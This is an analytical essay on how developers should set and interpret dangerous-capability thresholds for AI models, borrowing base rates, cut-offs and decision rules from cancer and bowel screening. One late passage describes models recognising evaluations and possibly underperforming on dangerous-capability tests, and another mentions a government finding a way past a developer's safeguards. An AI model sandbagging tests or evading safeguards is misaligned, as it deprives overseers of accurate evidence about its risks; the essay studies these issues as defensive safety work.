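A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards when new evidence arrives. In its lessons from the Active Site trial, METR suggests that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. That reasoning fails if the developer cannot roll back the release or if the harm in the meantime could be too great.

A developer can quickly withdraw and restore access to a hosted model, but not to weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* reports that the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 weeks after Anthropic released them in June 2026. The government then lifted the controls, and digit.fyi reported that Anthropic was preparing to restore global access to Fable 5.

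If a model should have been limited to vetted users but its developer missed the crossing and gave everyone access, the table's figures put the extra harm at about $5.6 billion a month, or $17 billion in total if the developer corrects the error after three months. If the developer had released the weights, the extra harm would be about $11.3 billion a month and would continue after the developer discovered the error, reaching $271 billion over two years. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the harm accrues evenly and that defenders do not adapt. The dollar amounts are as doubtful as the table, but the second total is 16 times the first, and only a factor of two comes from the guess about exposure. The remaining factor of eight comes from the harm lasting 24 months instead of three.

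The same test result could therefore be good enough to justify hosting a model but not releasing its weights, much as a batch of vaccine might be acceptable for monkeys but not for children. Some errors are irreversible even with hosting, because a developer cannot take back a protocol that a user has already saved or weights that someone has stolen.

### What a false alarm costs

Claude Fable 5 shows how strong safeguards can hinder a model's users. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, small AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. An Anthropic executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific work would also go to the weaker model (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*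 (2026), at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. The effect on users was uneven, though, because the classifiers blocked almost every question about biology.

Anthropic explained the choice on 7 August, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It knew the launch version of the classifier would produce many false positives and frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

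These were false positives about single requests, not a false alarm about the model. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon, so the model probably did need strong safeguards. If it hadn't needed them, every blocked request would have been a harm with no benefit.

The 85% also gives a rough estimate of how imprecise the first classifier was. If the new version catches everything harmful that the old one caught, at least 85% of the requests the old one blocked did not need blocking. Anthropic reports that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate for either version. Its account suggests that the classifier got better at telling benign questions from dangerous ones and that the boundary between what it blocks and allows also moved. Without the miss rates, outsiders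 cannot tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

Some of the burden remains. In August, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's verification programme gives life scientists who qualify access to several of its models with more permissive safeguards, which reduces the harm a false alarm does to them.

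Competitive loss is harder to document. Anterola and colleagues argue that a company whose rivals use weaker or less verifiable triggers will feel pressure to match them. They point to April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 tries. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anthropic still released it only to selected organisations, so the lack of a threshold did not lead to a race in that case.

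False alarms may also reduce public support for safeguards. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers at the launch. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that sessions stopped mid-task and that the over-blocking became a running joke. These reports are anecdotal, and no survey seems to have measured whether such episodes reduce support.

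A false alarm can still benefit the developer. METR argues that companies should deploy safeguards before they urgently need them, because stress-testing and customer feedback help reduce the safeguards' false positives. If models keep improving, a false alarm often puts safeguards in place only one or two models early, so the needless restriction lasts a few months.

### Who bears the cost

A false alarm harms the developer quickly, because customers complain or leave and a delayed release brings in no revenue. It also harms researchers whose work is blocked, and eventually patients if a treatment arrives later. Most of the harm from a missed crossing falls on the victims of an attack, who may have had no dealings with the company and may never learn that a model was involved.

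Suppose, for illustration, that a missed crossing costs society 1,000 units, of which the developer bears 50, and that a false alarm costs society 10 units, of which the developer bears 8. A missed crossing is then 100 times as costly as a false alarm for society, but only about 6 times as costly for the developer. A developer that weighed only its own costs would therefore want much stronger evidence than the public would before declaring a crossing.

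Such a bias can arise without bad faith, through small choices about borderline evidence. In Douglas's dioxin case, the paper industry asked for the last reading of the slides, which gave a lower estimate of risk and led Maine to relax its regulation. The lower estimate may have been correct, since the pathologists were using newer standards for classifying tumours, but a biased reading would have looked the same to outsiders.

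Anthropic and OpenAI gave Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, respectively, stronger safeguards without proof that the models needed them. OpenAI also judged that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which carries the most burdensome consequences in its framework. These cases count against a strong bias toward avoiding alarms, but they cannot rule out a weaker one, because a list of alarms leaves out the crossings that developers missed.

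Developers bear part of the harm from a miss. A company whose model helped to cause a disaster would lose customers, staff and political goodwill. Governments can also act before any disaster. According to pharmaphorum, the US government said it had imposed the June export controls because it had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's models. That case concerned safeguards rather than a capability determination, but it shows that a developer with weak protection can lose access to its foreign market within weeks.

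Liability is a weaker check. Victims would have to show that the attacker could not have carried out the attack without the model. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, which could be far less than the damage from the kind of attack the thresholds are meant to prevent.

Regulation so far adds little to a developer's cost of missing a threshold crossing. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. A company that misses a crossing while following its framework has not broken that rule, so a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one.

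One proposal is a minimum threshold shared by all companies. In cybersecurity, a model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the whole simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed token budget and a number of tries set in advance. The lower end of the confidence interval would have to be above zero. With the exact interval the proposal specifies, one success in any number of tries meets that requirement, so a single lucky run would trigger the safeguards, which the requirement was meant to prevent. A model that completes the attack 2% of the time would trigger them in 18% of ten-try tests. That is a reasonable rule if a missed crossing is much worse than a false alarm, and a shared threshold would let the public debate that judgement before any company had a score to defend.

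## What carries over from medical screening?

Doctors who screen healthy people for cancer use a noisy test to detect something they cannot see directly, and a missed case usually does more harm than a false alarm. They have worked for decades on how to turn such test results into decisions. AI developers can borrow their methods but lack most of the data that doctors use with them.

### Base rates

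When a test flags a model, the developer needs to know the test's precision, the chance that a flagged model has really crossed the threshold. Doctors call this the positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate, the share of true cases among all those tested.

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 5% of cases are true. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 are true, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950, so only 45 of its 140 flags are correct, or 32%. If half of the cases were true, the test would flag 450 true cases and 50 false ones, and 90% of its flags would be correct.

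Working in odds gives the same answer faster. The test flags 90% of true cases and 10% of the others, so a positive result multiplies the odds of a true case by nine. At a base rate of 5%, the odds go from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of 32%. A negative result divides the odds by nine.

For a developer, the equivalent of the base rate is the prior, the probability before testing that a new model has crossed the threshold. This probability rises with each release as models grow more capable. The table shows the same hypothetical test at several priors.

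| Prior chance of a crossing | Chance after an alarm | Chance after a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 97% | 31% |

For an early model, most alarms are false and an all-clear is very reliable. For a late one, an alarm only confirms what the developer already suspected, and even after an all-clear there is nearly a one-in-three chance that the model has crossed the threshold. A developer that gives an all-clear the same weight at every release will trust it too much as models improve.

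### A prostate cancer trial in Finland

The Finnish prostate cancer screening trial produced real figures close to these invented ones. *Specificity of serum prostate-specific antigen determination* (Määttänen, Hakama and colleagues, 2007) covers the trial's first round, in which 20,794 men took a blood test for PSA, a protein made by the prostate. Cancer raises PSA, but so does harmless enlargement of the prostate. Men with a reading of 4 ng/ml or more were referred for a biopsy, and men with 3.0 to 3.9 were referred only if another check was positive. The table leaves out 102 men who tested positive but did not have the biopsy.

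| | Cancer | No cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive screen** | 508 | 1,358 |
| **Negative screen** | 42 | 18,783 |

The screen caught 92% of the diagnosed cancers and gave negative results for 93% of the other men (its specificity). Fewer than 3% of the men had cancer, so only 27% of the positive results were right. Specificity fell with age, from 97% at 55 to 88% at 67. It can also vary among AI models, since those just below a capability threshold produce more false positives than those far below it.

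The 42 missed cases include only cancers that were diagnosed between screening rounds, because the trial did not biopsy men with negative screens. The true number was probably much higher. *False-positive screening results in the Finnish prostate cancer screening trial* (Kilpeläinen, Tammela and colleagues, 2010) cites a study that biopsied men with readings of 2.1 to 4.0 and found cancer in 24.7% of them.

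Kilpeläinen and colleagues followed the Finnish men through three screening rounds, four years apart. One man in eight had at least one false positive. More than half of those men had another at a later screen, compared with about 5% of men whose previous result was normal. Men with a false positive were also 1.5 to 2 times as likely to skip the next round, a response similar to alarm fatigue in hospitals. But 28% of the men with a false positive in the first round received a cancer diagnosis within 8 to 11 years, so some of the "false" positives were early warnings or came from tumours that the biopsy had missed.

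Screening can also do harm when the result is correct, because it can find a real cancer that would never have come to light in the patient's lifetime. This is called overdiagnosis. *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer*, a systematic review, reports estimates for the Finnish trial of 4 to 26 extra cancers per 1,000 men invited, depending on their year of birth, and rates this evidence as very uncertain. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports on the larger European trial, which includes the Finnish one. After 23 years, the screened group had 30% more diagnoses and 13% fewer prostate cancer deaths, and screening had prevented one death for every 456 men invited.

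Estimates of overdiagnosis depend heavily on how long researchers follow participants. In *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis*, Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues (2026) analysed a British trial of a single PSA test. Five years after the test, about 80% of the cancers it had found looked like excess diagnoses. After 15 years the figure was 11.7% (95% interval 0 to 26.7%), because many of the cancers would have caused symptoms by then.

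The AI counterpart of overdiagnosis is correctly finding a dangerous ability in a model that nobody would have misused. Safeguards on that model burden users without preventing any harm. Brentnall and colleagues point out that observing overdiagnosis directly would mean finding cancers and not telling the patients, which would be unethical. The equivalent for AI would be to release dangerous models without safeguards and count the attacks.

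### Cut-offs and their hidden costs

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The table shows five points on the curve for the invented test described earlier, with a dangerous model at 55, a harmless one at 45 and noise of 5 points.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
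| 45 | 98% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 47.5 | 93% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 50 | 84% | 16% | 0.68 |
| 52.5 | 69% | 7% | 0.62 |
| 55 | 50% | 2% | 0.48 |

A useless test would lie on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The area under the curve, 0.92 here, is the chance that a model above the threshold outscores one below it.

A test can have a large area under the curve and still have its cut-off in the wrong place. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, point out that dividing every patient's predicted risk by ten leaves the area unchanged, although doctors would then tell a patient with a 40% risk that it was 4%. An elicitation gap can have the same effect on a capability test. Applying the 10-point gap from the earlier example to both invented models leaves the area at 0.92 but lowers sensitivity at a cut-off of 50 to 16%.

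Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or the height of the curve above the diagonal. The usual advice is to pick the cut-off where it is highest, which is 50 in the table. Youden wrote in 1950 that the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true only when half of the people tested are ill. The index gives equal weight to the two *rates*, and one error changes a rate more when the group is small. If 25 of 100 people are ill, one false negative lowers sensitivity by 4 points, while one false positive lowers specificity by only 1.3 points, so the index counts one false negative as heavily as three false positives. If 75 are ill, the ratio is reversed.

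This makes Youden's index a poor guide for a series of models. Using it at a prior of 5% implies that a missed crossing is 19 times as serious as a false alarm, and at 80% a quarter as serious. A developer using it at every release would treat a missed crossing as less serious as crossings became more likely.

Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis, requires the user to state the cost ratio:

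net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate) / cost ratio

The result is measured in true cases found, after subtracting a penalty for false alarms. Doctors can work out how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm by asking how likely a disease must be before they would act. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this link by equating the expected gain from treating a sick patient with the expected loss from treating a healthy one. Someone who would act once the risk reaches 10%, or odds of 1:9, treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

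In an example by Vickers and colleagues, 10% of men with raised PSA have a dangerous cancer, and a further test has 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity. With a cost ratio of 9, the formula gives the test a net benefit of 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9/9, or 0.03, which is equivalent to finding three dangerous cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies. Doing a biopsy on every man has a net benefit of zero. With a cost ratio of 49, the test has a net benefit of 0.038 and a biopsy for every man has 0.082, so it would be better to skip the test and do a biopsy on all of them.

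The same calculation works for the invented capability test, with a prior of 20% and a cost ratio of 20. Using Youden's index to set the cut-off at 50 gives a net benefit of 16.2 crossings caught per 100 models. Putting safeguards on every model without testing gives 16.0, so the test is hardly worth running at that cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to 45 raises the net benefit to 17.5.

A developer can also use net benefit to decide when to stop relying on test results that clear a model. With 90% sensitivity and specificity and a cost ratio of 20, safeguarding every model becomes the better policy once the prior passes 31%. In the previous section's invented example, a miss was 100 times as costly as a false alarm for society but about 6 times as costly for the developer. With those costs, safeguarding every model becomes the better policy above a prior of about 8% for society and 60% for the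 developer. Between 8% and 60%, a developer weighing only its own costs would still clear models on a test result that the public should not accept.

### How England chose a cut-off for bowel screening

In England, people aged 50 to 74 receive a home kit every two years that measures blood in their faeces. Anyone whose result is above the cut-off is offered a follow-up examination, usually a colonoscopy. The UK National Screening Committee recommended a cut-off of 20 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram, but England has used 120 and is due to finish moving to 80 by March 2028. *Model Health and Resource Consequences* (Whyte and Sun, 2025) predicts a year's results at each cut-off.

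| Cut-off | Positive tests | People attending follow-up | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 102,551 | 78,522 | 6,292 |
| 80 | 139,566 | 106,863 | 6,955 |
| 20 | 393,667 | 301,425 | 12,088 |

At a cut-off of 120, the programme examines about 12 people for each cancer it finds. Lowering the cut-off to 80 requires about 43 more examinations for each extra cancer found. The predictions for lower cut-offs are rough because they rest on a pilot study with only 73 cancers. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) reports an expected 867 fewer deaths a year after 25 years at the new cut-off.

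According to Cancer Research UK, England is lowering its bowel screening cut-off in steps because a lower cut-off increases demand for colonoscopy and pathology services. The cut-off therefore reflects how many examinations hospitals can do as well as the value of finding a cancer. A developer short of biosecurity experts could end up with a lenient cut-off for the same reason, and should disclose that reason if it does.

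The programme also chose how often to test. *Impact of changes to the interscreening interval and faecal immunochemical test threshold* (Li, Seedher and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a single test at a cut-off of 120 catches only 47.8% of cancers. Screening still works because a cancer is detectable for an average of 3.4 years before it causes symptoms, so the next test may find it. When the pandemic cut colonoscopy capacity, Li and colleagues compared two ways to reduce the number of colonoscopies. Raising the cut-off to 180 would mean 29% fewer colonoscopies and 6% fewer cancers detected, while testing every three years would mean 36% fewer colonoscopies and 20% fewer cancers detected.

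### Two tests in a row

Bowel screening combines a cheap test for millions of people with an expensive examination for the few who test positive. Suppose a developer does the same, using a screening test with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, then a confirmatory test with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It declares a crossing only if both are positive. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

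- sensitivity: 0.95 × 0.85 = 81%
- false-alarm rate: 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5%

At a prior of 5%, 14% of the screen's alarms are correct, compared with 74% of those the expensive test confirms. The developer runs the expensive test on only a third of its models, but it misses 19% of crossings, compared with 5% using the screen alone.

For dangerous capabilities, the cheap screen is a set of automated benchmarks, and the confirmatory test may be a human uplift trial. The next table assumes benchmarks with the rates above, a trial the size of Active Site's (76 people per group), and a crossing defined as an uplift of 2.8×. It uses the power figures calculated earlier for that trial and again assumes independent errors.

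| After a positive benchmark, the developer declares a crossing | Crossings caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| immediately, without a trial | 95% | 30% |
| only if the trial finds significant uplift | 69% | 1.5% |
| unless the trial rules out an uplift of 2.8× | 90% | 15% |

A biopsy or colonoscopy is much more accurate than the screen before it, so doctors can reasonably let it overrule a positive screen. A human trial of an AI model measures the danger more directly than a benchmark does, but is much noisier. If a developer lets a trial with no significant result cancel a benchmark alarm, it will miss nearly a third of crossings. It is safer to let the alarm stand until a trial shows that the uplift is small.

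OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a related arrangement that combines automated tests, which can keep up with frequent releases, with expert-led "deep dives". The deep dives check that the automated tests measure the right things, so they are partly quality control on the screen. Medical programmes also need this.

### Where the parallel fails

The Finnish researchers could estimate their test's sensitivity because they had biopsy results and a national cancer registry. Nobody has a list of models that had verifiably crossed a capability threshold when developers tested them. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* correctly defines a test's sensitivity separately for each level of danger, but its analysis is theoretical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful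 capability, and that most evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risks. Even a perfect record would at first be weak evidence of high sensitivity. If a test had caught all of ten verified crossings, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, by the formula for repeated failures.

A screening service also tests a population, while a developer decides about one model at a time. England's bowel screening programme processes almost five million kits a year, so its managers can compare predicted error rates with what happens and adjust the cut-off. A developer with a few releases a year has no such record, so it has to set its prior by judgement. If one reviewer puts the prior at 5% and another at 20%, then after the same alarm from the 90% test, the first should put the chance of a crossing at 32% and the second at 69%. If they write their priors down, they can at least see that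 they disagree about the model and not about the test. The stakes differ too. Bowel screening can miss half of all cancers in a round and still save lives, because each miss harms one person, but a single missed crossing can put a dangerous model in the hands of millions.

Repeated testing also helps less with AI. Li and colleagues assume that each bowel test is independent, so two rounds at 47.8% sensitivity would catch 73% of the cancers present throughout. But errors repeat when their cause persists, as the Finnish men's false positives show. An enlarged prostate, for example, is still there at the next test. Successive models from one company often share training methods and test questions, so their results resemble repeated tests of one man more than tests of many men. If the prior chance of a crossing is 20% and the developer runs the 90% test on two nearly identical models, two independent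 clear results would reduce that chance to 0.3%. If the second result only repeats the first one's error, the chance stays at 2.7%, the same as after the first result.

Finally, a blood sample gives the same reading whether or not the patient knows about the test, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that frontier models can often recognise an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that this ability appears to grow with model size, and describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. If models used this ability to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, the tests would be least sensitive for the most capable models, where developers most need them to be sensitive.

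The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being in a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Evaluators could use this method to check for hidden abilities, but only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

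## How can a decision rule weigh the evidence against the costs?

A developer can use a short calculation to decide whether to add safeguards, given the probability that its model has crossed a capability threshold and a cost ratio, R. The table sets the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the cost of a missed crossing at R. Correct decisions cost nothing.

| | Model is above the threshold | Model is below the threshold |
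|---|---|---|
| **Add safeguards** | 0 | 1 |
| **Do not add them** | R | 0 |

If p is the probability of a crossing, adding safeguards has an expected cost of 1 − p, and leaving them off has an expected cost of p × R. Adding them is cheaper when

p > 1 / (1 + R)

With a cost ratio of 19, the developer should add safeguards once the probability passes 5%. The trigger point is 50% with a ratio of 1 and 1% with a ratio of 99.

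The same formula appears in research on when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although doctors have not widely adopted it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1/(1 + B/H) in *The threshold model revisited*. B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment. By the same logic, the cost of a missed crossing is only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If they would have prevented half of the harm, the cost ratio is half as large as if they would have prevented all of it.

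Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the cost, which a developer could easily do. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, so the cost of a miss has to allow for the chance that nobody misuses the model. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is already about additional expected harm, so that chance already counts in deciding whether the model has crossed it.

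The trigger point should change with the stakes. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls it "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". In the earlier cyber example, a missed crossing did 16 times as much harm when the developer released the weights as when it hosted the model. If the cost ratio is 10 for hosting, it is 160 for open weights, and the trigger point falls from 9% to 0.6%, assuming a false alarm does the same harm in both cases. If people can't agree on one ratio, a developer can report what the decision would be at several. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026), which applies the same formula to allocating donated kidneys, reports results at seven ratios fixed in advance, from 0.1 to 9.

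### The cost ratio inside a confidence level

A decision rule implies a cost ratio even if the developer never mentions costs. Suppose a developer adds safeguards unless the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold. Turning the interval into a probability requires a prior, which here is a view, held before the test, of how large the ability is likely to be. If the prior is flat, meaning that all values are equally plausible, and the estimate's errors follow a bell curve, there is a 5% chance that the true value lies above the upper end of the interval. The developer therefore adds safeguards whenever the chance of a crossing is more than 5%, which is the right policy for a cost ratio of 19.

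| The developer adds safeguards | Trigger point | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| if the estimate is above the threshold | 50% | 1 |
| unless the one-sided 90% bound is below it | 10% | 9 |
| unless the one-sided 95% bound is below it | 5% | 19 |
| unless the two-sided 95% interval is below it | 2.5% | 39 |
| only if the one-sided 95% lower bound is above it | 95% | 1/19 |

The last rule resembles ordinary significance testing. A developer that waits for 95% confidence that a model has crossed the threshold acts as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a missed crossing.

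Manufacturers face the same problem when they decide whether a production process is precise enough. In *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, Jiang and Yang (2026) use each estimate and its standard error to calculate the probability that a process fails the standard, then compare this with a limit set by the costs of wrongly passing and wrongly failing it. They note that if the factory looks only at the estimate, a process exactly at the standard passes about half the time. They also warn that the normal approximation behind the probability can be inaccurate for small samples, which applies to uplift trials too.

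### Claude Opus 4 under the rule

The planning trial for Claude Opus 4 estimated an uplift of 2.53×. Anthropic considered 2.8× or less acceptable and 5× or more a significant additional risk. The next calculation is not Anthropic's. It uses the standard errors already derived for the three possible meanings of ±, and a flat prior on the logarithm of uplift, which makes a doubling from 1× to 2× as plausible as one from 2× to 4×. The chance that the true uplift exceeds a line is the share of a bell curve beyond

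z = (ln(line) − ln(estimate)) / standard error

If ± is half the width of a 95% interval, the standard error of the log uplift is 0.285. For the 2.8× line, z is (1.030 − 0.928)/0.285, or 0.36. Under a normal distribution, that gives a 36% chance that the true uplift exceeds the line. Each cell below gives the chance of exceeding the line, then the cost ratio above which the developer should add safeguards.

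| If ± means | Opus 4 above 2.8× | Opus 4 above 5× | Sonnet 4 above 2.8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 29%; ratio above 2.4 | 0.01%; several thousand | 0.5%; about 200 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 36%; 1.8 | 0.9%; about 120 | 4.7%; about 21 |
| Standard error | 43%; 1.3 | 11%; 8 | 20%; 4 |

If the threshold is 2.8×, the rule gives Opus 4 safeguards under every interpretation of ± as long as a missed crossing is at least two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic's decision to add them therefore does not depend on a precise cost ratio. If the threshold is 5×, the rule adds safeguards under the most likely interpretation of ± only if a missed crossing is at least about 120 times as bad. The choice of threshold matters more here than the choice of confidence level. A table with only two columns does not show this, because it treats a model at 2.9× and one at 6×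 as equally bad to miss.

Sonnet 4 is the closer case. On the most likely reading, it passes at a cost ratio of 19 and fails at 39, which is why its one-sided 95% bound, 2.77×, is below 2.8× while its two-sided interval extends to 3.0×.

These chances describe uplift on a written planning task. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. It called text-based trials much weaker proxies than real scenarios, but kept a similar uplift threshold to be conservative.

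### A sceptical prior

Few experts would agree with a flat prior, which gives as much weight to an uplift of 50× as to one of 1.5×. Anthropic measured 1.53× for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its previous round of testing, and Sonnet 4 reached 1.70× in the same trial as Opus 4, so a sceptic might expect Opus 4 to be near 1.6×. A weighted average on the logarithmic scale combines this prior estimate with the trial's, weighting each by one over its squared standard error. The table shows this calculation for the most likely reading of ±.

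| Prior for the uplift of Opus 4 | Chance above 2.8× | Add safeguards if the cost ratio exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 36% | 1.8 |
| Centred on 1.6×, 95% range 0.8× to 3.2× | 10% | 9 |
| Centred on 1.6×, 95% range 1.1× to 2.4× | 0.8% | about 120 |

At a cost ratio of 19, the first two priors lead to safeguards but the third does not. The third is hard to defend because it rests on two noisy results, one of which shares a control group with the Opus 4 result, and assumes that a larger model will perform much like smaller ones. A developer that expected each model to improve on the last would use a higher prior. Centring it on 2.5×, with a range of a factor of two either way, gives a 32% chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

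### Limiting one error instead

Many practitioners find it easier to limit an error rate than to choose a cost ratio. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) argues that costs are harder to select and to interpret. The Neyman-Pearson approach limits the rate of the worse error, then makes the other error as rare as possible. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the example of a doctor who might accept a 5% chance of telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy, then look for the test rule with the fewest false positives within that limit. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) adds that such methods can control the chosen error rate even when the base rate is unknown.

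In the invented test, a dangerous model scores 55 on average, a harmless one scores 45, and the noise is 5 points. Limiting missed crossings to 5% requires a cut-off of 46.8, at which 36% of harmless models set off a false alarm. With the same limit on missed crossings, halving the noise raises the cut-off to 50.9 and reduces false alarms to 0.9%.

The second result is worse than it looks because the developer now misses a dangerous model more than five times as often as it flags a harmless one. Lowering the cut-off to 50 would reduce missed crossings to about 2% and raise false alarms only to about 2%. If the prior chance of a crossing is 20%, the 5% limit implies a cost ratio of about 15 with the noisy test and about 1 with the precise one. A developer that uses a fixed limit should therefore tighten it as its tests improve and calculate the cost ratio that the limit implies. Vaccaro and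 colleagues consider a missed crossing the worse error, but their recommended 95% power at a 5% level allows both errors at the same 5% rate.

The limit is also hard to verify. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that when a rule's observed error rate equals the limit, its true rate may well be higher. By the formula for repeated failures, a rule would have to catch all of 59 known crossings for a developer to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 5%, and nobody has 59 verified crossings.

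### Who has to prove what

A Neyman-Pearson test limits how often the tester wrongly rejects the null hypothesis, which is the one the tester starts from. If the null is "not crossed", the 5% limit applies to false alarms. The cut-off in the noisy example is then 53.2, and the developer misses 36% of dangerous models. If the null is "crossed", the developer misses 5% of dangerous models and the false alarm rate is 36%. The test is equally noisy in both cases, but the choice of null determines whether its errors fall mainly on the public or on the developer and its users.

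A dispute over a lake in Oregon shows how much the choice of null hypothesis can matter. In 2001 the US Fish and Wildlife Service recommended minimum water levels in Upper Klamath Lake, partly to limit the algae that use up the oxygen two endangered fish need. A National Research Council review examined nine years of data and found no scientific support for a link between higher water and better water quality. *Merging Precaution with Sound Science under the Endangered Species Act* (2007) tested the same data against the opposite null, that an extra metre of water would reduce the algae by a given amount. The data ruled out a reduction of 50% (P = 0.04), but not one of 30% (P = 0.20) or 10% (P = 0.58). They therefore neither showed that higher water helped the fish nor ruled out a large benefit. The article argues that the law had already settled how to handle that uncertainty, because Congress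 wanted the species to have the benefit of the doubt.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the burden on manufacturers in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), its guidance on whether new diabetes drugs cause heart problems. It set three zones for the risk ratio, the rate of heart problems with the drug divided by the rate without it:

- If the upper end of the 95% interval was 1.8 or more, the company needed more evidence before applying for approval.
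- If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require another trial afterwards.
- If it was below 1.3, the company generally needed no further trial.

The FDA added that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper end below 1.8.

In *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the agency withdrew this guidance. None of the completed trials had found an increased risk of heart problems from restricted blood flow, and some had found a lower risk. The draft that replaced it asks for a large safety database, including at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug. The trials had lowered the prior probability that the next drug would harm the heart, so a heavy burden of proof was no longer worth its cost. AI developers should expect the opposite, since the prior probability that a model has crossed a threshold rises as models improve.

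### Treat, test or wait

A developer does not have to decide at once. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave doctors three options: withhold treatment, test further, or treat without testing. Two probabilities separate them. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas, which in terms of the cost ratio are

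testing threshold = (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + Se × R]

test-treatment threshold = Sp / [Sp + (1 − Se) × R]

Se is the test's sensitivity and Sp is its specificity. If the probability of disease is below the first threshold, even a positive result would leave it under the trigger point, so the doctor waits. If it is above the second, even a negative result would leave it over the trigger point, so the doctor treats. The test is useful only when the probability is between the two thresholds.

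The table applies the formulas to AI, using a cost ratio of 19. The third row uses the earlier figures for a trial the size of Active Site's, under a rule that clears a model only if the trial rules out an uplift of 2.8×.

| Further test | Not worth testing below | Add safeguards without testing above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 0.6% | 32% |
| 95% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 0.6% | 49% |
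| Trial the size of Active Site's (95%, 50%) | 2.7% | 34% |

With a flat prior, Opus 4 had a 36% chance of being above 2.8×. Neither the first test nor the trial could have cleared the model, so only the second test could have changed the decision. With the wider sceptical prior, the chance was 10%, and all three would have been useful. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies the same reasoning to a rapid tuberculosis test, which is not useful for a patient whose probability of disease would stay above the treatment threshold after a negative result.

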